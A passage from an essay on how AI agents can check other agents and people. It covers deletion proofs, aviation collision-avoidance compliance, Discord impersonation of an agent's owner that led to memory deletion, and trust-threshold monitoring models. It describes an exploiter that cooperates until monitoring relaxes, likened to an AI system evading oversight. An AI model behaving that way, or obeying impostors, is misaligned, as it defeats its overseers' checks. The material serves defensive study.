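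τ²-bench has this problem too. On 33 of 146 tasks, its official check accepted at least one answer with a missing step or a slightly wrong detail. Advani's counts rely on that benchmark's grading, so they may leave out some false reports.

*Veritas* mainly describes a system that writes new checks automatically, as a buyer's agent would have to do for each unusual job. Under one of its rules, the database takes precedence over the conversation whenever it contains the relevant information. In a banking task, an ordinary coding agent wrote a check that accepted a customer's identity as verified because the conversation mentioned a date of birth. Veritas's check looked for the verification in the database, found none and rejected the work.

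Checks written this way tend to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, checks from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions and rejected 89% of the deliberately damaged solutions that the official tests also rejected. If a buyer used a check with those rates on 1,000 jobs from a supplier who does 90% of them correctly, it would reject 495 good jobs and 89 bad ones, so about 85% of the rejections would be false alarms. A check on a customer file should do better, because Terminal-Bench is a hard setting, but a buyer who withholds payment on every rejection could soon run out of willing suppliers.

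The remedy is to test the check before using it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested official checks with a correct solution, an empty one, several slightly wrong ones and, where they could, correct ones that looked different. The buyer can do this with a short customer file it has already cleaned by hand. If the check rejects "St." where the buyer wrote "Street", it needs loosening.

### Promises that leave nothing to inspect

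These methods do little to verify the deletion, which is the other half of the $40 job. Promises of non-use (not training a model on the records or writing to the people in them) and secrecy (not letting anyone else see the records) are just as hard to check.

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) explains that anyone can copy ordinary digital data, so a holder can't prove that they have deleted every copy. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (2025) adds that no method can perfectly detect the theft of such data.

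Quantum data is an exception because an unknown quantum state generally cannot be copied. Broadbent and Islam's scheme encrypts a message into quantum states, and the recipient can prove that it has given up the ability to read the message, even if it later gets the key. That would suit a storage company better than an address cleaner, which needs the key to do its job and could write down the addresses after reading them. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) addresses this problem with a scheme in which a server processes the data without decrypting it and then proves deletion, but the server has to be a quantum computer.

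Even an operator who wants to delete the file may fail. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) explains that an agent's replies and summaries can still contain information from a message the user has deleted. *MemCut* (2026) reports that after messages were deleted, the facts they had disclosed could still be recovered from agents' long-term memory 85% to 99% of the time.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether deleted information could still be recovered from an agent. They gave an agent running on a small Qwen model an invented secret, deleted the original record, and then asked about the secret. They also asked a matching agent that had never seen it. A single question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two-thirds of cases and never from the second. A buyer could plant a fictitious customer in the first file it gives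 a remote agent, then hire the agent again from a new account and try to get it to reveal that customer.

Success would show that the information had survived, but failure would show very little. Suppose the buyer puts the chance that a copy survives at *p*, and the test detects a surviving copy with probability *d* and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that a copy survives is

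*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *p* = 20% and *d* = 5%, the chance falls only to 19.2%. With *d* = 95%, which is realistic for a test that looks for leftover duplicates in a file, it would fall to 1.2%. For deletion, *d* is likely to be low, because an operator can keep a copy where its agent never looks.

That leaves three ways to protect the data, and the buyer has to choose among them before sending it.

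**Withholding** data is the most reliable option, because a recipient can't keep or leak what it never received. The buyer can remove phone numbers and purchase histories, since fixing an address doesn't require them. Names are harder to withhold because the remote agent uses them to find duplicates. Replacing each name with a fixed code would hide it, but "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" would get unrelated codes, and the agent would miss the duplicate. The buyer could instead run the remote agent's software on its own machine, if the operator were willing to hand it over.

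**Attested processing** of the full file protects well against carelessness, because the approved program never writes the records to a log or backup. As already described, it is still weak against an operator who owns the machine, and when the agent calls an outside model.

**Penalties** can apply to any job, but they depend on someone discovering the cheating. If an operator gains *g* by keeping the file, and the buyer has a probability *q* of discovering and proving it, the penalty must exceed *g*/*q* to make cheating unprofitable. If the file is worth $200 to a spammer and the chance of proof is 2%, the penalty must exceed $10,000, and few operators would deposit that much for a $40 job. Planting a different fictitious customer in each supplier's copy raises *q*, because a message to that customer then points to one supplier. An established company also has to consider its reputation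 and privacy law. A penalty gives an operator a reason to build better deletion tools, but it won't help an agent like Ash notice a copy it has missed.

For this job, the buyer would do best to strip the file down to names and addresses, plant a fictitious customer in it, and hire an operator that would suffer if caught misusing it. If the names alone are too sensitive to risk, as with a clinic's patients, the buyer should clean the file in-house.

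## When a person has to comply

The buyer's agent will sometimes depend on a person as well as on other software. Before the job starts, it may need a manager to approve the $40. Afterwards, it may want someone to visit an address in the cleaned file and check that it has a letterbox. Here, identity means whether the person approving the payment is the manager. Authority means whether that manager may spend the money and let customer data leave the company. Performance means whether the person sent to the address went there.

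Aviation has the best evidence on how well compliance checks perform. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is an automated system that predates language-model agents. The computers in two aircraft coordinate maneuvers to avoid a collision, and the pilots must then carry them out. Engineers later added a check on whether the pilots comply, and measured both the collisions it would prevent and those it would cause.

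### How two aircraft agree

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes how the system works. In outline:

1. Each aircraft's TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, direction and altitude from the replies.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the two aircraft are closest.
3. At cruising height, it warns the crew of traffic when about 48 seconds remain.
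4. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb, climb".
5. The first unit to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other unit to the opposite one. Both units repeat their messages every second.

If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher Mode S address (the transponder's identification number) switches. The software allows each pilot five seconds to begin the manoeuvre.

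The message between the units is a protocol signal. It shows that the other aircraft's computer has chosen "descend", but not that its pilots are descending.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet, at night, on crossing routes over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was also guiding a late Airbus to another airport from a second workstation, and maintenance work had switched off his visual collision warning. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

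| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | The pilot pushes the nose down, and in the same second TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew begins about two seconds later |
| 21:34:59 | The copilot says that TCAS advises a climb. The pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
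| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller is busy with the Airbus and does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two planes died. According to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, BFU investigators concluded that both crews had followed their training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator taught its crews to follow TCAS. The investigators also found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

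The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions and obeyed the one ranked higher in its manual, so it was neither careless nor defiant. A person who ignores an AI agent's request may likewise be obeying somebody else, and the agent won't learn this by checking that the request arrived.

### Why version 7.0 did not reverse its advice

Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7.0, which could reverse its advice during an encounter. A reversal would have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, as it was already doing. BFU lists the conditions for one:

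- The predicted gap at the closest point must be larger in the new direction, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds must have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds must remain before the predicted collision.

These conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in TCAS. But the two aircraft started only about 50 feet apart in altitude and then descended together. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from the European air-traffic organisation, says that version 7.0 would not reverse its advice while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other. It names this flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident in Japan.

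Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar describe a second weakness in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*. Each unit predicted its aircraft's path by assuming that the pilots would follow its advice. If pilots told to climb descended instead, their unit kept predicting a climb, so the original advice still looked good. The Tupolev's unit was advising a faster climb eight seconds before the collision.

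The other aircraft's unit does not assume that the disobedient crew is complying, because it tracks where their aircraft is going, but it may not be allowed to reverse the advice. When two TCAS aircraft have coordinated their advice, only the one with the lower Mode S address may start a reversal, and only one reversal is allowed per encounter. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, notes that this rule can block the aircraft whose pilot is complying. This happens when the disobedient aircraft has the lower address, because only its unit may then reverse the advice, and that unit wrongly assumes its crew is obeying.

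### What version 7.1 watches

Version 7.1 has each unit compare its own aircraft's vertical speed with the advice it gave. If the two disagree, the unit predicts the path from the aircraft's actual movement instead of assuming compliance. It is then more likely to choose the direction the pilots are already flying. The new version also relaxes the 100-foot condition.

As before, only the aircraft with the lower address may start a reversal. Its unit changes its advisory and sends the change to the other aircraft's unit, which then reverses too. The pilots who obeyed the first advisory hear "climb, climb NOW" and have to switch from descending to climbing because the other crew did not comply.

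Version 7.1 added a check of whether a unit's own aircraft is complying, according to Zeitlin and colleagues, who report on the technical committee that evaluated the change. EUROCONTROL's briefing says less precisely that the version detects the other aircraft's non-compliance, which is how it would look from the cockpit of the aircraft that complies. The own-aircraft check makes sense given the priority rule, because the unit that is allowed to act now has the information it lacked.

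Version 7.1 also reworded an advisory that some pilots misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant climbing or descending more slowly, but some pilots did the reverse. AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) reports that these advisories made up nearly two-thirds of all advisories in European airspace, and that European specialists found training alone had not solved the problem. Version 7.1 says "level off, level off" instead. If people keep misunderstanding an agent's instructions, the agent should probably rewrite them before it adds more checks.

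### How often it happened and how much the change helped

Zeitlin and colleagues count 12 known incidents after the end of 2000 in which a needed reversal came late or not at all: eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. Most were found only because someone had started a monitoring programme. Records from the Boston area also showed that most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly to advisories, and a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction.

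To estimate a rate, the researchers took one large European airline that had two such incidents between TCAS aircraft in 14 months, while flying 30,190 hours a month:

2 / (14 × 30,190) ≈ 4.7 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per flight hour.

An estimated 0.46% of such incidents end in a collision. With 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, that comes to about one collision every four years. But this figure is based on only two incidents, so it is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the incident rate runs from 5.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 1.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which corresponds to anything from one collision in 30 years to about one a year.

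Chludzinski compared the old and new versions on more than eight million simulated encounters, many of them timed to be as difficult for TCAS as possible. A near-collision here means the aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically at their closest point.

| Encounter | Near-collisions that only version 7.1 avoided | Near-collisions that only version 7.1 had |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
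| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows the downside of checking people who were complying all along. In most of those 23 cases, an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet a minute was advised to go the other way. It needed time to level off and reverse, and the unit's estimate of its movement lagged behind. The two aircraft therefore seemed to be moving in the same vertical direction, and TCAS issued an unnecessary reversal. Chludzinski considers this acceptable because the combination of high vertical speed and coarse altitude reporting that caused most of these cases is rare.

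The stress test was designed to find failures, so its counts can't be read as rates for ordinary flying. Other simulations used encounters modelled on real traffic and measured the risk of a near-collision as a share of the risk without TCAS. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, ran 500,000 encounters based on recent US radar data. Zeitlin and colleagues report earlier runs that tested only the new reversal rules. In all of these, one pilot ignored the advice:

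| Traffic model | Source | Version 7.0 | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2008 data | Espindle and colleagues | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| US, older model | Zeitlin and colleagues | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European | Zeitlin and colleagues | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| International standard | Zeitlin and colleagues | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The check reduces the remaining risk by about 2% to 24%, and by 46% in encounters built to resemble the known incidents. So it works well on the problem it was made for, but that problem is a small part of what can go wrong when a pilot ignores TCAS.

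Compliance reduces risk far more than the new check does, and the check removes only a little of the risk added when a pilot doesn't follow the advice. Espindle and colleagues found a risk of 1.59% when both pilots followed it, about a sixth of the risk when one pilot did not respond.

Zeitlin and colleagues also found that the change adds risk only if pilots follow more than about 99% of advisories, a rate that looked unrealistic given the Boston records. As compliance falls below that level, keeping the old version soon becomes about seven times as risky as upgrading. European rules required existing aircraft to have version 7.1 by December 2015.

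### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent should base its plans on what people are doing rather than what they were told to do. Suppose the buyer's agent asks an employee to pause all mailings while it replaces the customer file. The employee replies "done" but has paused only one of two mailing lists. An agent that relies on the reply could cause half the customers to get letters at their old addresses. An agent that checks both lists can wait or ask again. It doesn't have to force the employee to comply, just as version 7.1 doesn't force a pilot to climb.

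The rule about who may start a reversal is also worth copying with care. If two agents can both change a joint plan, they may do so at the same time and conflict again, so it helps to give one of them priority. But that agent must be able to see whether the people on its own side are following the plan.

AI agents will often lack several of the conditions that make TCAS work, including a shared aim. Both flight crews want to avoid a collision, so neither has a reason to rig its TCAS unit to hide what it is doing. But a contractor's agent might have good commercial reasons not to report that the contractor is late, so the buyer's agent can't leave the check to it.

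TCAS also has better evidence than most agents do. It measures the other aircraft's distance with its own antennas, whatever the other crew says, but it gets the altitude from that aircraft's transponder. The FAA warns that TCAS depends on that altitude being accurate and offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. An AI agent that has hired someone over the internet may have only the text and photographs that person sends.

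The one advantage most AI agents have over TCAS is time. At low altitude, TCAS issues its advice only 15 to 20 seconds before the closest point, which leaves little time to notice disobedience. The new rules cut near-collisions by about 24% there, compared with about 50% higher up. Engineers tried a package of changes that included checking compliance sooner, but it caused problems in significantly more encounters than it improved. An agent waiting for an employee to pause a mailing list can usually allow an hour and then ask what happened. If the employee was already doing it, the agent has only sent one unnecessary message.

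### A copied display name

An agent should check a person's identity and authority before checking performance, because it shouldn't carry out an order from the wrong person, however well it could check the result. Another case from "Agents of Chaos", the two-week trial of six agents, shows how uneven an identity check can be.

A researcher changed their display name on Discord, the chat service, to match that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the trick in the channel where the two had already been talking, because Discord gives each account a user ID that does not change with the name. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same copied name. The agent had no record there of the earlier attempt and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then followed orders that only the owner should have been able to give, including one to delete the files that held its memory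 and instructions.

The impostor had the same user number in both channels, so the agent could have caught them in either, but it checked the number in only one. The obvious fix is to have ordinary software make this check instead of the language model. The software can store the owner's user number and compare it with the sender's in every channel, before the model reads any message. This takes almost no computing time and doesn't depend on the agent remembering an earlier suspicion.

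A matching number identifies only the account, and someone else could be using it after stealing the owner's password or picking up an unlocked phone. That risk is probably acceptable for ordinary requests, but an order to erase an agent's memory is rare and hard to undo. The agent should confirm such an order through a separate channel that the owner set up beforehand, such as a prompt on a second device. A reply in the same chat wouldn't confirm the order, because an impostor could send that too.

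The agent should check a person's authority separately, even when it is certain of their identity. A genuine manager may be allowed to approve a $40 payment but not the transfer of personal data to an outside company. A colleague in the same chat may be who they say they are but have no right to give the agent orders. The agent should look up these limits in the organisation's own record, as it would for another agent.

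### What a signed payment mandate proves

Payment systems are designed to establish identity and authority together. In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol that Google published in September 2025, a user who is present uses a key on their own device to sign a cart mandate, which approves a particular basket of goods at a particular price. A user who will be away can instead sign an intent mandate, which sets conditions for a purchase, such as a type of product, a price limit and an expiry date. The agent then buys when it finds something that meets those conditions.

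A valid cart mandate is strong evidence that somebody with access to the user's device approved the goods and price it lists, and that nobody has altered the terms since. This protects the shop against a customer who later denies the order, and the customer against an agent that changes the basket after approval.

The signature doesn't show what the person understood. Suppose the manager's screen shows "Clean customer file, $40", and the manager approves it with a fingerprint. The mandate is genuine, but the manager may not have realised that every customer's name and address would go to an outside firm. If the buyer's agent wrote the summary, its mistake becomes part of what the manager signed. The signature also doesn't show whether somebody was rushing the manager, or whether the company allows this manager to buy such services.

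An intent mandate leaves more undecided because the person never sees the final purchase. A request for "an address-cleaning service under $50" would cover both careful and careless suppliers. The payment network can check the price and the date, but deciding whether the purchase is what the person wanted takes judgement.

The best way for an agent to check consent is to show the person the term they would most regret missing. For the $40 job, that term is the transfer of customer data, not the price. The agent could ask the manager to choose which columns of the file may leave the company, a question that is hard to answer without reading it. The agent should save such questions for important decisions, since people who approve dozens of requests a day soon stop reading them.

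### Hiring somebody to go and look

An agent can't visit a street, so it may hire a person to do so. Suppose the buyer's agent pays somebody to photograph the letterboxes at ten addresses from the cleaned file. Like a "completed" message, the photographs come from the party who gets paid for them. They could be old, show another street, or come from an image generator. A location stamp helps a little, but software on the phone can fake it.

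The agent can borrow two methods from the checks on remote software. It can send a new code shortly before the visit and ask the worker to write it on paper and hold it in the picture. That makes an old photograph harder to reuse, though it does not prove where the worker took the new one. It can also include some addresses it already has reliable pictures of, without saying which. If the worker invents three of the ten photographs at random, two known addresses give a 53% chance of catching at least one of them:

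1 − C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) = 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%.

With four known addresses the chance rises to 83%, but the agent then spends 40% of its budget on houses it didn't need to see. If only one address matters, the agent would do better to get evidence from somebody else, for example by posting a letter with a code and asking the customer to confirm the code.

An honest worker may send the wrong photograph because two streets in the town have similar names, or because the letterbox is inside a locked hall. The agent should ask the worker what happened before it withholds payment.

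### When checking makes people less willing

People may also respond badly to being controlled. The best-known evidence is *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006). Students played in pairs, here called employer and worker. The worker started with 120 points and the employer with none. The employer received two points for each one the worker gave up. Before the worker chose an amount, the employer could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Workers said in advance what they would give in each case.

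Workers gave less on average when the employer imposed a minimum of 5 or 10 points than when the employer could have imposed it but left them free. With a minimum of 5, they gave an average of 25.1 points if left free and 12.2 if the employer imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. The employer therefore earned about 50 points by leaving workers free and 24 by imposing the minimum in the first case, and 46 and 35 in the second. A minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for the lost goodwill, and the two averages were about equal. Purely selfish workers would have given nothing when free and exactly the minimum when forced, so imposing it would always have earned the employer more. Many workers who gave less said that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

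Later experiments make the result look less general. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the treatments with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. Some workers again gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to make control backfire. In *Legitimacy of Control*, Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) found that the hidden cost disappeared when the control was not aimed at a particular worker.

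These results are also hard to apply to direct checks because the employers in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment restricted what workers could choose and did not inspect what they had done. A worker may resent a compulsory minimum but not mind somebody looking at a photograph that was part of the job. The employers were also people, and workers might take less offence, or more, at a routine check by software. A pilot, for example, is unlikely to descend out of resentment that a computer measures the aircraft's vertical speed.

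The experiments still give agents a reason to check people in the least insulting way that works. An agent can announce the check before the person accepts the job, apply it to everybody and explain its purpose. It should be most careful where it depends on effort it can't specify or measure, such as a worker noticing an empty house and mentioning it without being asked. There is less goodwill to lose where the task is simple and the result is easy to see.

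Privacy limits what the agent should collect, even when the person doesn't object. The agent could track the worker's phone all day to confirm ten short visits, but it would also learn where the worker eats, worships and sees a doctor. The photographs may show neighbours and car number plates, and those people haven't agreed to be recorded. European data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose, which here might be one picture of each letterbox and the time of the visit. The agent should delete the pictures once it has checked them, though the worker can confirm the deletion no better than the buyer could with the customer file.

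## Reputation and past conduct as reasons to check less

Suppose the buyer's agent sends a customer file to the same remote agent every week, and the first ten come back clean. Inspecting the eleventh as thoroughly as the first seems wasteful. Most people would say the buyer now trusts the remote agent, but "trust" has several meanings, and they lead to different advice about how much to check.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that an agent trusts a counterparty if it checks the counterparty less often after seeing it behave well. Economists have often measured trust by cooperation instead, such as how much money an investor hands to a stranger who may keep it all. But an investor can hand over money and still watch the stranger's every move, so this measure confuses trust with one of its possible effects.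 Psychologists tend to define trust as a belief that the other party is honest and well-meaning. Researchers can't observe that belief directly in a person or a language model, but they can count how often an agent checks if they have access to the records.

Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task at hand. The same history could be good enough for handling a shop's mailing list but not a clinic's patient records.

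### The threshold strategy

Perret and colleagues build on a model from Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*. Two players meet for many rounds, and in each round both choose to cooperate or defect. For the remote agent, cooperating would mean cleaning the file properly, and defecting would mean skimping. Finding out what the partner did costs ε. The classic strategy for such games is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it has to pay ε every round. The trusting strategy saves most of that cost:

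1. Play Tit-for-Tat and monitor every round.
2. Keep a score, which is the partner's cooperative moves minus its defections.
3. Once the score reaches a threshold θ, cooperate by default and monitor each round only with probability *p*.
4. If a check reveals a defection, return to Tit-for-Tat and monitor every remaining round.

Its competitors include players who always cooperate, players who always defect, and an exploiter that cooperates until the score reaches θ and then defects in every round. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

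Their main example has 50 rounds, θ = 3, *p* = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, in units where a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player. With a partner who always cooperates, the monitoring costs are:

- constant monitoring: 50 × 0.25 = 12.5
- the trusting strategy: 3 × 0.25 + 47 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 3.7

The trusting player saves about 8.8 units, which is nearly 18% of everything it could earn from 50 rounds of cooperation.

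In return, it accepts some undetected cheating. If the partner turns after round 3, the expected number of bad rounds, including the one in which a check finally catches it, is

(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*r* − θ</sup>) / *p* = (1 − 0.75<sup>47</sup>) / 0.25 ≈ 4,

where *r* is the number of rounds. That is an average, and about 6% of exploiters would get through ten bad rounds without a check.

Four unpunished defections gain the exploiter little. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *T*, is at most 2 in the model, twice the reward for honest cooperation. At that value, the exploiter earns 3 × 0.75 from the honest rounds, where its own monitoring reduces its payoff, and 4 × 2 from the rounds in which it defects, for a total of 10.25. Two trusting players who stay honest earn about 46 each, so losing the other 43 rounds of cooperation deters the exploiter.

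This deterrent disappears if the exploiter can start again under a new name. With new victims always available, it would repeat a cycle of three honest rounds and about four bad ones, earning 10.25 / 7 ≈ 1.5 per round against 0.9 for an honest player. A longer probation would make this less profitable, but the exploiter would still earn more than an honest player unless taking a new name reduced its earnings. The model doesn't include re-registration, which may matter more than the choice of θ or *p* for agents that can register again in seconds.

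The exploiter in the model also starts cheating as soon as it can, and every round has the same value. A real operator could clean forty small files honestly and then cheat on a large one. The buyer should therefore inspect an unusually valuable job in full, however good the operator's record is.

### When this kind of trust helps

To see which strategies last, Perret and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more. They measured how common cooperation became with and without the two trust-based strategies, the trusting one and the exploiter, in three types of game:

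| Game | When defecting pays | Effect of adding the trust-based strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Whatever the partner does | More cooperation at every monitoring cost tested |
| Snowdrift | Only if the partner cooperates | Little change |
| Stag Hunt | Only if the partner defects | Little change, unless players make mistakes |

A supplier who can save money by skimping on a file is in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, the trusting strategy was the most successful at intermediate monitoring costs. When monitoring costs were very high, players who always defect were the most common, though the trusting strategy still raised cooperation. Two agents that only need to agree on a file format are closer to a Stag Hunt. Once both use the same format, neither gains by switching, so players who never check do well and the more careful trusting strategy adds little.

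Han and colleagues found that the trusting strategy does best over many rounds and at intermediate stakes. This fits the result about the effort of monitoring, since higher stakes make that effort smaller relative to what a check protects. At high stakes constant monitoring is justified, and at very low stakes even the initial checks may take more effort than they are worth.

Trust is more useful when players make mistakes. If an honest partner slips in 2% of rounds, a player who monitors all 47 rounds after the threshold has a 61% chance of seeing at least one slip, while a player who monitors a quarter of them has a 21% chance. Seeing fewer slips helps because Tit-for-Tat punishes every slip it sees, and two Tit-for-Tat players can retaliate against each other for many rounds after a single error. When the model included errors, trust raised cooperation even in the Stag Hunt, and in the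 Prisoner's Dilemma it helped most when players slipped in 2% to 3% of rounds.

The benefit comes from not retaliating over errors rather than from not knowing about them, and a buyer who finds a bad file can simply ask for a correction. The model also gives a partner no way to regain lost trust. After one detected defection, the trusting player monitors that partner for the rest of the game, which costs about 11 units if the partner turned after round 3. Most real buyers would hire somebody else or put a repentant supplier through a second, longer probation. Perret and colleagues suggest studying such a probation and note that a cheat would have to behave well for a long time before it could exploit the buyer again.

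The best value of *p* also depends on the game. Monitoring 4% of rounds after the threshold instead of 25% increased cooperation in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers set θ and *p* themselves rather than letting them evolve, so the model supports the general pattern of checking closely at first and occasionally later, but not particular values of θ or *p*.

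### What a clean record covers

Three clean rounds are enough in the model because its players are simple. Three rounds expose a player who always defects, but a real agent that spoils 10% of files has a 73% chance of passing three inspections in a row. A buyer who can tolerate only one bad file in a hundred needs about 300 clean inspections, by the earlier formula for random audits. For many buyers, then, a record will never justify much trust on its own.

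The record also covers only the conduct that somebody checked, so 50 well-cleaned files are no evidence of 50 deletions.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose agent A gets 95% of easy files and 60% of hard ones right, while agent B gets 97% and 85%. If A takes 95 easy files and 5 hard ones, its overall score is about 93%, while B scores 91% by taking 50 of each. A buyer who compares the totals would hire A for a hard file, even though B is better at both kinds. Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific skill and issued by another agent or an industry body. This would solve the problem if the issuers have tested the skill themselves.

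### Do language models use the record?

A buyer could give a language model its suppliers' histories and let the model decide how much to rely on each supplier. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested this with two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. Each model saw how two peers had answered five earlier questions, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The model then saw both peers' answers to a new mathematics or coding question and gave its own.

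The researchers trained the models with rewards for correct final answers and then changed how the peers behaved. In one test they swapped the peers, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong and the other right. In another, both peers were wrong. When the peers showed their reasoning, the models' accuracy was:

| Model and subject | Peers as before | Peers swapped | Both peers wrong |
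|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, coding | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, coding | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Accuracy barely changed after the swap. If the models had relied on the histories, they should have followed the wrong peer and their accuracy should have collapsed, so they were mostly ignoring the records and judging the answers directly. That was the better policy in this test because the peer with the bad record happened to be right. The last column is more worrying. Qwen solved 65% of the mathematics questions without peers after similar training, but 5% when two wrong peers gave only their answers.

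Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, that splits the model's task into two stages. In the first stage, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees these profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Training also rewards the model for naming the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage.

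On coding questions where peers gave only their answers, splitting the task raised Qwen's accuracy from 75.7% to 77.0%, and adding the extra reward then raised it to 89.2%. Without splitting the task first, the same reward lowered accuracy to 55.4%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers instead of the history.

The researchers also tried the method on eight newer models. In the harder version, one peer was always right and three argued for subtly wrong answers. These are some of the results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when the peers gave only their answers:

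| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With peers and profiles from their history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B, after training | 55.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The larger models improved without extra training, and the leading ones picked out the reliable peer from its history more than 85% of the time. But the test had only 40 questions, and GPT-5.2's gain over the version without history comes from two of them. The comparison also doesn't show whether these larger models needed the two stages, since the alternative gave them no history. The histories were also unusually informative because one peer was always right, and a buyer choosing between real suppliers will rarely find one like that.

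A model that has learned to use peers' records is also more vulnerable when a trusted peer becomes unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers on models using their method, accuracy fell sharply, by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. The swap resembles the exploiter in the threshold model, but the method lacks that model's occasional checks, which would catch it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying too much on a peer that later fails or comes under an attacker's control.

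Another option is to keep the record outside the agents. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate program that scores every message for six faults, including factual errors, contradictions and irrelevance. It then calculates how often each agent has committed each fault over a chosen period, so old conduct drops out of the record. The scores come from attention weights, numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly it draws on each part of a text. The program does not compare messages with the facts, so a buyer would do better to fill such a record with the results of its own inspections.

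### When a trusted agent gets more data

In the threshold strategy, trust changes only how often an agent checks, but it can also change how much information an agent shares. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 conversations between two agents, one holding sensitive information and the other needing some of it for a task. The 19 scenarios covered office work, deep-sea archaeology and a colony on Mars. In one, a project manager's agent asks for the team's total staff cost, and the other agent can answer with a single figure or add names, salaries and home addresses.

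The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They then measured the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the agent revealed more than the task required:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this rise is built into the experiment, because the trust setting controlled how strictly the agent applied its disclosure rules and how much detail it added. The differences between models are more informative. GPT and Llama were equally discreet at low trust, but Llama revealed far more at high trust, so an agent's discretion towards strangers may not predict its discretion towards partners.

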